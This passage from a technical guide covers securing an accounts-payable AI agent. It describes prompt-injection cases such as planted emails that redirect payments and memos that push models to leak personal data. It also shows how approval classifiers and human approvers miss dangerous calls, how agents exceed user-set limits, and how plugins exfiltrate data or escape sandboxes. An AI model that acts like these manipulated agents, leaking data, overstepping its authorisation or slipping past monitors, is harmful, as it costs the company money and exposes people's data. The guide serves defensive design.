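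The two systems suit different problems. The boundary designed by Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda, a data-software company, doesn't track where the model got each argument, so it would need the supplier's record or a person to catch the false account. But it can remove bank details from `get_supplier` replies before the model reads them, so the model can't leak them from there. FORGE lets the model read the details and has to catch them when the model tries to send them.

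| System and test | Security failures, without and with | Tasks completed, without and with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, Qwen3-max, run by Li and colleagues | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 43.1% | 12.95 times the running time |
| ToolFence, same test | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| FORGE on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% | 7.70 seconds a run instead of 5.93 |
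| Trusted boundary on copies of Jira and ServiceNow, four models | 57.6%, 0.2% | 79.1%, 60.9% | No extra model calls |

Only the CaMeL and ToolFence rows are directly comparable. The first three rows give attack success rates. In the last row, a failure means that protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through, so an agent could fail without any attacker. The FORGE row's baseline already repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which had cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%.

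FORGE's result depends heavily on the labelling method. Palumbo and colleagues used the same software to run the rules of FIDES, another research system. Those rules refuse any consequential call once untrusted text is in the context. Security was about the same, but the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62.5% under the rules that examine individual arguments.

Enforcement can also help an agent complete its tasks. On airline tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark with long written policies, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse. When FORGE blocked a call, the agent received an explanation and could then correct its mistake. An earlier version of the system had raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026).

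The fall in completed tasks at the trusted boundary is partly due to the choice of tasks. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials of 71 tasks and chose most of the tasks so that the policy would have to act. Twelve tasks asked for something the policy should refuse or hold, so the agents couldn't complete them. Only five should have passed unchanged, and on those the agents still did what the user asked 90% of the time. The share of trials that a language model judged both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

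The same trials show why written rules for the model are a poor substitute. Adding six data-handling rules to the prompt cut the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data that the model should never have received still entered its context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

### Data that leaves through permitted arguments

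Arguments can also leak data. Suppose the invoice plugin's publisher writes in its documentation that each lookup must include the supplier's bank details for a compliance check, and the tool has a free-text `notes` field. The model may legitimately have those details from an earlier `get_supplier` call. If it puts them in `notes`, its call to `lookup_invoice` would have a permitted name and valid types but would send the bank details to the publisher.

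Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of disclosure in August 2026. They gave five models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call to draft a product offer. A memo in the context claimed, with varying degrees of pressure, that the call had to include the personal details. The policy given to the model varied too:

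| Policy the model saw | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Don't send these four fields | 14 of 30 |
| Don't send them, and this rule overrides any memo | 8 of 30 |

Models violated an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. When a model disclosed anything, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four values. Neither DeepSeek model disclosed anything under the strictest policy, but each of the three Claude models did at least once.

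The study used one task and ran each combination of model, memo and policy once, so its results can't be used to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall rate of 20.8%, the lowest, is partly an artefact, because the software couldn't extract arguments from ten of its 24 replies and counted those as safe. Dong and colleagues captured the calls on their own machine and never sent them. The result is still strong evidence that a model with access to a value shouldn't automatically be allowed to put it in every argument.

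Reading the model's explanations would not have been enough to find the disclosures, because the two DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions without mentioning an exception to the policy. The check has to compare the source of each argument's value with the tool's destination. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that does this, but they tested it only by replaying calls from 12 sessions. It blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. For the accounts agent, the company can start more simply by removing free-text fields from any tool that sends data to an outsider.

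### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan fails when nobody can write it before reading the data. In *Trident*'s main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests and to pay from the team account. The planning model needs the email to plan the task, but reading it also exposes the model to an attacker's line about a new bank account.

*Trident* lets the planner ask limited questions. A model without tools reads an email and can answer only from a fixed list, such as yes or no to "Does the email contain an invoice?" The system counts the bits of information these answers could carry against a budget, β, and counts signals such as a refused call against a second budget, σ. With everything else fixed, an attacker can choose between at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. For example, three yes-or-no answers and one signal of success or failure make four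 bits, which allow at most 16 courses of action.

The bound limits how much the attacker can steer the agent, and every call must still pass the administrator's policy. For payments, the policy includes a template with a blank for the account number, which the system fills only from the company's vendor records. The email can influence which known vendor gets paid but can't introduce a new account. The template also caps the amount, because in the example there is no trusted record of what the caterer is owed.

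Across four models, agents using Trident completed 54% to 74% of such tasks under attack, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed held calls. Trident's paper acknowledges that no policy can always separate what the user wants from what an attacker wants if the user says only "Do what Jane's email says". The accounts team should therefore word its requests more narrowly.

### Policies that nobody maintains

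Somebody has to write a rule for every sensitive argument and update it when the tool changes. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, lists this as a weakness of the system, along with the fatigue of users who must approve exceptions. Willison reports having trouble with such policies despite two decades of experience in application security. Tallam and Miller expect large companies to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend writing them all in one policy language that people can test and audit.

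The rules also depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. Removing fields from replies at a boundary requires knowing which fields a reply contains, but Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared them. They propose giving every such description a named owner and releasing changes to it together with changes to the policy. They concede that automatic checks can find contradictory rules but can't determine whether the owner chose the right limits.

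These checks take modest work for the accounts agent. Its six tools have perhaps ten arguments that could cause harm, and the accounts team already knows most of the rules. A company with hundreds of tools should start with those that send data out or spend money.

### When a model writes the wrong rule

Having a model translate a written policy into code saves effort but can introduce mistakes that the code then enforces. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's policy five times. Each translation agreed with a judging model on every decision in its practice examples. In 15 new trials of each translation, two did as well as human-written rules, but one blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts at one task.

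The written policy required a particular reason only for cancellations under travel insurance, but the translation required one for every cancellation. The practice examples couldn't reveal this error because the policy forbade every cancellation in them, so a rule that refused all cancellations would have scored perfectly. Using the same model as translator and judge added to the problem, since it could misread a sentence the same way twice.

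The researchers reply that a translation comes with no guarantee and that people must validate it before use. They recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule comes from a requirement. A company should also test the rules on calls that must succeed. For the payment workflow, these should include an unusual but legitimate payment, such as the first one to a supplier's newly confirmed account.

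ToolFence makes a new translation for every request, so nobody can review it in advance. To limit the damage from a bad translation, it takes each tool's type and effect from definitions the company has fixed, regardless of what the compiler writes. The compiler can still authorise the wrong payment if it mistranslates the clerk's request.

### Harm that stays within the rules

Even correct rules let some attacks through. In one of ToolFence's tests, the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord. The payment passed the source check because the user had named the account. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limit of checking where values come from. They suggest adding detection and model training to reduce the remaining attacks, but they haven't tested the combination.

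With the repeated request, most of the attacks that AgentDojo still counted as successful against FORGE were blocked calls. In the others, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer, which required no tool call. FORGE checks the agent's actions but not what it tells the user. The attack success rate was 0.2% when counting only attacks that had an effect.

At the trusted boundary, agents gave away four protected email addresses that the software had successfully removed, working each one out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden field and reported how many records matched each search, which was enough to reveal part of the field's contents. Millstone and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rounding the counts, refusing searches that match very few records, or limiting how many searches an agent may run.

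The accounts team faces the landlord problem when a clerk copies `ACCT-7731` into the request from a supplier's convincing letter. The payment passes all four checks because the number now comes from the clerk, so staff still have to confirm the new account with the supplier.

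## Asking a person to approve a call

Some calls depend on facts the company's systems don't record, such as whether a supplier really changed banks. The platform can hold such a call until a person decides. People lose concentration quickly, so the owner has to choose carefully which calls to hold and what the approver sees.

### Which calls to hold

Four questions help to sort the calls. Could the company undo the call? How much could it cost? Does it send money or data outside the company? Did any of its values come from a doubtful source? For the accounts agent, the answers are:

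| Tool | Can the company undo it? | Value at risk | Reaches outside? | Doubtful values | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mailbox` | Changes nothing | Low | No | None | Never |
| `lookup_invoice`, on the company's machine | Changes nothing | Low | No | Invoice number from an email | Never |
| `get_supplier` | Changes nothing | Bank details | No | Supplier named in an email | Never |
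| `send_email` | No | Depends on the contents | Yes | Recipient or text from an email | If the recipient is not on record or the text includes company data |
| `update_supplier` | Yes, but not payments already made | Every later payment | No | Account number from an email | The agent can't call it; staff confirm and enter changes |
| `start_payment` | Rarely | The full amount | Yes | Account number from an email | If the account is new or the amount is large |

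The company has to weigh the answers together. A reply confirming receipt of an invoice leaves the company and can't be recalled, but a mistake in it does almost no harm. Every payment is hard to reverse, so a rule based on reversibility alone would hold them all for approval. A threshold on the amount also needs a limit on each supplier's daily total, or an attacker could avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

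Approval should never override a prohibition. If the company has already paid invoice 4471, the workflow should refuse to pay it again, without asking the clerk. If a payment proposed during the scheduled nightly run needs approval, the platform holds it until someone arrives in the morning to review it.

### Binding the approval to exact values

Suppose the agent again proposes to pay `ACCT-7731`, the account number from the supplier's email. The clerk should see something like this:

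```text
PAY 1,840.00 EUR
To:         supplier S-208
Account:    ACCT-7731  (not the account in the supplier's record)
Source:     account number taken from an email, not confirmed
Invoice:    4471
Asked by:   clerk-1182, through accounts-agent

[Approve this payment]   [Refuse]

Agent's explanation (may be false): "Routine payment of invoice 4471."
```

Ordinary code that the agent can't alter should build this card from the call itself. If the model wrote the card, an email that misled the model could mislead the clerk too. The clerk should also answer on a page the agent can't write to, because in BodySnatcher the attacker could approve a request through the same impersonated conversation.

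Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much it matters who writes the card that describes a call to its approver. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager, and the misled agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when the agent's own description left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when trusted code listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's card and 98% with the trusted one. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The researchers did not test human approvers, who may read a card less thoroughly than a model does.

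After the clerk approves, the platform must make sure that it runs the same payment:

```python
def run_approved(approval_id, call):
    approval = APPROVALS.take_once(approval_id)    # approved and unused, or None
    if approval is None or time.time() > approval.expires_at:
        raise Refused("ask again")
    if digest(resolve(call)) != approval.digest:   # looks up the account again
        raise Refused("the payment has changed, ask again")
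    return pay(approval.payment)                   # the values on the card
```

`digest` computes a hash of the supplier, account, invoice and amount, so a change to any of them requires a new approval. `resolve` fills in the account from the supplier's record if the call leaves it out. Without that step, someone could redirect the money by changing the record after the clerk approved a payment to S-208. `take_once` stops the same approval from releasing two payments. The approval might expire ten minutes after the clerk gives it, however long the request waited beforehand.

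European payment rules already require much of this. Kodathala and colleagues explain that for remote payments, the payer's authentication code must be tied to the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Agent software often lacks such a link. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could test for it, four (LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a CrewAI hook) allowed the call to change after approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected changed arguments.

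### When the exact action looks harmless

An approval card can be accurate and still leave out a fact the person needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted text leads the agent to put raw invoice rows in `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send the file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look right, but they don't show that the file contains those rows.

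The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions on such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
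| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because only 20 people used each display and the difference from the full log could be zero. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, the last two displays each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. For the accounts agent, the card for an outgoing email should still show where each attachment's data came from, since the clerk is unlikely to work that out from a log.

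### Why a tool's own label can't decide

MCP servers can attach labels called annotations to their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that can help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation or how to treat a call:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite data | True |
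| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

The default values describe the riskiest case, so an unlabelled tool gets the most caution. If the server is trusted, a client might skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one.

A false read-only label from an untrusted server would remove the approval prompt, just as it could cause a permission policy to produce the wrong result. The platform can add a prompt because of an untrusted label, but it should never remove one for that reason.

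Even an accurate label leaves out much of what the owner needs to know. A read-only tool changes nothing, but the agent may still send data to the publisher in the call's arguments. Labels also don't show how much money is at stake or which other tools the agent has. The administrator should therefore record in the company's own policy when each tool needs approval.

### Questions from a server during a call

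A server may also send the user a question, such as whether to go ahead with a deletion. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, it can do so only while processing a request from the client, so a plugin can no longer make a question appear when nobody has called it. Earlier versions only recommended this restriction, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

The server answers the call with a question instead of a result. If the payment workflow sits behind such a server, its reply might be:

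```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay 1,840.00 EUR to S-208, account ACCT-2045?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
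    }
  },
  "requestState": "<protected by the server>"
}
```

The platform shows the question, then resends the original call with the clerk's answer and an unchanged `requestState`. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the platform to show which server sent the question. The clerk can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window counts as cancelling. A server must not use a form to request passwords or payment credentials.

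`requestState` lets the server continue without storing anything, but it passes through the client, which could alter it. Körbächer (2026), *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives the example of a client that edits unprotected state to skip the confirmation and substitute another file. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to detect changes to any state that affects authorisation. It also advises them to include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's important arguments. These measures don't stop someone from using the same state twice, so a payment server must keep its own record of used confirmations. If a client can't show the question, Körbächer advises the server to refuse the operation.

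This links the question to a call, but the server still writes the question. When Kodathala and colleagues tested MCP's Python developer kit, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical forms, and both payments ran after the user accepted. A company can use these questions for servers it runs itself, but it needs to show its own approval card for a stranger's plugin.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

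Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they examine plans more closely than single commands.

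Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing approval prompts with an automatic check.

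Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

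A platform can ask for approval less often by letting a person approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes this option in its survey of approval designs. For example, a clerk could approve the morning's payments as one list, provided the approval covers every account and amount on it.

### Approval by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, a second model, called a classifier, makes most approval decisions instead of the user. Fixed rules first allow simple actions such as reading files. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and planted text in a result can't reach the classifier directly.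 But the classifier's input may not show where a value came from.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In tests with the safety firm Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks.

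Those commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to judge. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that deliberately left the user's limits unclear. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that exceeded those limits, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Stronger models did not reliably help. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the checker had no access to it.

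When the researchers stated the missing rules and retested those actions, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of them and blocked fewer legitimate actions. Codex still approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it rated the possible damage as small.

### Choosing who decides

Once someone has written down a limit, ordinary code can often enforce it without a second model. Hossain and colleagues used code to compare each proposed action with the user's restriction and the history of the files involved. With two agents, it cut the number of malicious runs that caused harm from 110 of 240 to 13, while completed harmless runs fell from 214 to 206. Fixed rules make mistakes too, but different ones:

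| Who decides | Typical error | Best use in the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Approves out of habit, especially after many prompts | Facts outside the records, such as a supplier's confirmation by telephone |
| A second model | Treats a vague request as permission | Free text, such as the contents of an outgoing email |
| Fixed rules | Repeat their author's mistake on every matching call | Amounts, accounts, duplicate invoices and deliveries |

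The fixed rules should run first and decide every call they can. The second model can then stop a suspicious email or refer it to the clerk, but it should not be able to release a payment that the rules have held. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. If there is too little evidence to apply the rules, the card should show the clerk what is missing.

### From 200 prompts a day to five

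Suppose the accounts agent makes 200 calls a day and the platform asks about every one. The company could cut the prompts like this:

| Calls | Per day | Settled by fixed rules | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail, invoices and supplier records | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Payments | 25 | 22 match an order, a delivery and a long-standing account | 3 |
| Emails | 15 | 13 use a standard reply to an address on record | 2 |
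| Total | 200 | 195 | 5 |

In the volunteer study, the median time for a prompt with a short description was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, the clerk would spend about 54 minutes on 200 prompts. If the clerk spent the same time on five requests, each would get almost 11 minutes, which is forty times as long and enough to telephone a supplier. If all 200 prompts showed the consequence of the call, at 33.2 seconds each, the clerk would need an hour and 51 minutes a day.

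The clerk needs a specific task for each of the five requests, such as confirming a new account by telephone before the approve button works. Fewer prompts alone won't make the clerk careful, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Nearly all of the requests will also be legitimate, which encourages the clerk to approve them out of habit.

An attacker who controls the agent can also bring back the flood of requests by making the agent ask repeatedly. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against their own design, which limits requests. The platform should merge duplicate requests and stop an agent after several refusals. If the accounts agent usually asks for approval five times a day and suddenly asks thirty times in an hour, the platform should suspend it and alert an administrator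 instead of showing the clerk all thirty cards.

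## Confining plugins and shutting off a bad one

Suppose a new version of the invoice-lookup plugin passes review but is malicious. Policy checks and approvals cover the calls the agent makes but not what the plugin's own code does during or between those calls, so the damage depends on what that code can reach.

### What an unconfined plugin can reach

A plugin has the most access when the platform loads it into the agent's process. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes Skillware, a framework that loads modules this way for speed, and acknowledges that an unvetted module would share memory with the host program. Such a module could read the clerk's access token or replace the function that checks the policy. Skillware's developers rely on a vetted registry for now and plan a sandbox for outside extensions.

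A local tool server runs as a separate process, but usually under the agent's account. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentBound* that the server then inherits the agent's privileges. It can open the same files and connect to the same internal network. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. If the invoice plugin inherits all the agent's variables, it can read the workflow account's credential as well as its own.

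A container doesn't properly confine code if its settings are wrong. Unit 42 attacked a mock investment assistant that ran Python code in a container and still obtained credentials in two ways. A folder shared with the container for exchanging files also held sensitive files. The container could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that issues access tokens to programs on the provider's machines.

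### Running the plugin in a sandbox

A sandbox is a boundary that limits what a program can reach, whatever its code tries to do. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by where that boundary lies. Containers and operating-system rules restrict a program that still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape. A language runtime such as WebAssembly confines only code built for it. SideKernel uses a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which an attacker must also break through. A virtual machine is the safer choice for running a plugin from an unknown developer on a machine that holds payment credentials.

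The owner also has to check which programs a sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs. Anthropic's documentation says that local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it with the user's full access. It suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine so that one boundary covers everything. This protects the rest of the computer, but the invoice plugin could still read another plugin's key inside the same boundary. The accounts platform should therefore give each plugin its own sandbox, separate from the agent's. `lookup_invoice` doesn't need to read the company's files or start other programs, so its sandbox can block both.

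NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* covers another product, a sandbox for whole agents. Both products have defaults that an administrator should change on a machine that can spend money:

| Product | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The sandbox is off | `sandbox.enabled: true` |
| Claude Code | If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable: true` |
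| Claude Code | Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files | `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, plus rules for any other credential files |
| OpenShell | If the kernel can't restrict file access, the sandbox runs without that restriction | `compatibility: hard_requirement` |
| OpenShell | When it inspects requests, it logs forbidden ones but still forwards them | `enforcement: enforce`, after a trial period |

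### Limiting outgoing connections

The most reliable way to stop a plugin from sending out data it can read is to give its sandbox no network route except through a proxy that allows only listed addresses. Setting the usual proxy environment variables isn't enough, because malicious code can ignore them. OpenShell puts the sandbox in a separate network that can reach only the proxy. It also always blocks the address range that cloud metadata services use.

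Even if the platform lets `lookup_invoice` connect only to the archive, the plugin may be able to send data out through that connection. If the archive is a hosted service with many customers, the plugin's code could contain a key to the attacker's account there and upload the company's invoices to it. An address rule would allow this. By default, OpenShell's proxy checks only the host, the port and the program making the connection, then relays any data. If the administrator turns on inspection, the proxy can also limit the kinds of request, such as allowing the plugin to read invoices but not upload them.

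*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that even when a plugin is confined, sensitive data can leave in an ordinary argument sent to an authorised destination. *AgentKernel* (2026) objects that sandboxes mostly grant all access or none. It proposes creating a new list of permitted access for each call, based on the agent's identity and where its inputs came from.

A plugin can also get around its confinement through its replies to the agent, which the platform has to allow. A malicious reply could lead the agent to email company records to an outsider without the plugin itself contacting a forbidden address. The checks on `send_email` have to block that email.

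### Using a key on the plugin's behalf

The plugin needs access to the archive but not to the key. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and adds it to permitted requests. `lookup_invoice` sends a request without a key. The broker checks the destination and operation, removes any credential the plugin supplied, adds the company's key and forwards the request. It then returns the archive's answer without the key. Removing the plugin's credential also prevents the upload to an attacker's account.

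*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company where a proxy beside each agent's container holds all the keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys. The proxy also limits where the agent can send requests, how many it can send and how large each one can be.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in a sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers found no key in its environment variables, its request headers or the usual credential files. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive also got no key. All 16 checks had the expected result. The researchers did not test redirects, which could send a request with its key to another address. Separately, one request failed because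 the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address, but the key stayed secret.

A stolen key works from anywhere until somebody cancels it. If a broker holds the key instead, it can cut off a bad plugin by refusing further requests, but until then the plugin can misuse whatever the key allows. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without their broker, and excessive permissions improved least, from 20 to 15 on a scale where 25 is worst. The scores are the researchers' own judgement, but it makes sense that this threat improved least, because hiding a key from a plugin doesn't reduce what the key can do.

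A daily limit on requests slows bulk copying. If the accounts team looks up at most 100 invoices a day and the archive holds 40,000, a broker that enforces that limit would make a full copy take 400 days. The broker should also check that the agent made the call behind each request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that ties each permission to one session, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it.

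### Declaring permissions with AgentBound

Somebody has to set these limits for every plugin. AgentBound sets them for MCP servers much as Android does for phone apps. A manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, and an enforcement engine runs the server in a Docker container that blocks all other access. The server's code doesn't have to change.

Bühler and colleagues built the list of possible permissions from 16 uses of agents in the research literature. They matched each use to Android permissions, dropped those that only make sense on a phone, and added desktop ones such as running commands and reading the clipboard. A manifest for the invoice plugin might contain this, with simplified field names:

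```json
{
  "description": "Finds a supplier invoice by its number",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ]
}
```

These entries let the server request outgoing connections and environment variables. Before the server starts, a person approves the exact ones, here a connection to the archive's address and the variable that holds the archive's key. With a broker, the plugin would not need the entry for environment variables. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, the engine stops the run.

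The engine attaches only the approved folders to the container, as read-only where possible, and sets only the approved environment variables. It also looks up the IP address of each approved host and sets a firewall to block all other addresses. But the container downloads and installs the plugin before the firewall rules take effect, so a malicious installation script could contact any address. A company can close this gap by installing the pinned files in advance on a machine without credentials. Unrelated websites may also share an IP address, so approving one host may let the plugin reach others.

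To test whether software could write the manifests, the researchers generated them for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which GPT-5 merged. The resulting manifests gave 83.1% of servers outgoing network access, 79.6% access to environment variables and 74.1% permission to read files. Since most servers need these kinds of access, restricting a plugin depends much more on specifying the exact addresses, folders or variables it can use than on the broad categories.

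The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on only 21 answers, 17 accepting the manifest and four rejecting it. Another four discussions were still open, and 71 developers never replied. In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions were identical for 28 of them and agreed on 96.4% of all entries. This percentage overstates how accurate the generator is, because most servers need only a few permissions and it also counts agreement on permissions a server doesn't need, such as camera access. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions the generator had left out, which would more often break a plugin than expose the company.

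Text in a dishonest publisher's repository could also mislead the model that writes the manifest, so the administrator should review the manifest as they would any other request for access.

Bühler and colleagues then ran a malicious server of their own and 14 malicious or vulnerable ones from two public collections. They count nine attacks blocked. These examples show where the limit lies:

| What the attack did | Result | Reason |
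|---|---|---|
| Read a private login key and sent it out | Blocked | The container had no access to the key file |
| Replaced the server's usual web address with another | Blocked | The firewall allowed only the approved address |
| Changed a tool's description after several calls, to make the agent read a file containing keys | Blocked | The container did not include the file |
| Used one server's description to redirect a cryptocurrency transfer made through another | Not blocked | The transfer used permitted access |
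| Inserted commands into a database query | Not blocked | The server needed the database |

The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of these servers themselves during testing, so the results apply to carefully chosen permissions. Confinement added only roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation.

### Keeping plugins away from one another

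AgentBound couldn't stop the redirected transfer because one model read the text from both servers. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, gives each plugin its own process, model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses a plugin and passes on the data it needs. If that plugin needs help from another, ordinary code in the hub asks the user before relaying messages between them in a fixed format. With this design, the invoice plugin's description would never enter the context of the model that updates supplier records.

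In a system without isolation, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission prompt, and each prompt included a warning. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many people would have approved the request despite the warning, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that many would. For about three-quarters of ordinary requests, isolation added less than 30% to the running time. Wu and colleagues found no loss of function, but in the later SEAgent tests IsolateGPT made far fewer correct tool calls than an undefended agent.

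*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) found that IsolateGPT's hub still trusted plugins' descriptions when choosing which plugins to use, and its model trusted their results when choosing the next step. A malicious ride-booking plugin could exclude a rival, end the task early or make the system report a higher price for the rival.

ACE removes both kinds of trust. A model first writes a plan from the user's request alone, without knowing which plugins are installed, and describes in general terms the tools it needs. A second step compares each description with each installed plugin separately, so one plugin's text can't cause another to be excluded. Ordinary code checks where the plan would send data. Each plugin then runs in its own container, and no model reads the results to decide what happens next.

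None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark made ACE call an attacker's tool. ACE completed 75.2% of the ordinary tasks with the best pair of models. The security score counted only calls to an attacker's tool, so a plugin returning a false price would not have counted as a successful attack. ACE relies on users to label their sensitive data and can't detect leaks of unlabelled data.

### What to record for each call

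An investigator needs to reconstruct what a plugin did after the fact. Suppose `lookup_invoice` gave the amount of invoice 4471 as 1,840 euros when the company owed 1,480. The purchase order allowed up to 2,000, so the payment went through. The platform's log entry for that payment could be:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c-90318",
  "run_id": "r-5521",
  "time": "2026-12-03T09:14:07Z",
  "caller": "clerk-1182",
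  "agent": "accounts-agent",
  "tool": "payments/start_payment",
  "plugin_version": "payments@3.2.0",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "S-208", "invoice_number": "4471",
    "amount": 1840, "account": "ACCT-2045"
  },
  "sources": {
    "supplier": "request:clerk-1182",
    "invoice_number": "request:clerk-1182",
    "amount": "call:c-90317",
    "account": "supplier-record:S-208"
  },
  "policy": { "version": "41", "decision": "allow",
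              "rule": "amount-within-order" },
  "approval": "not required",
  "result": { "status": "paid", "payment_id": "P-77120" }
}
```

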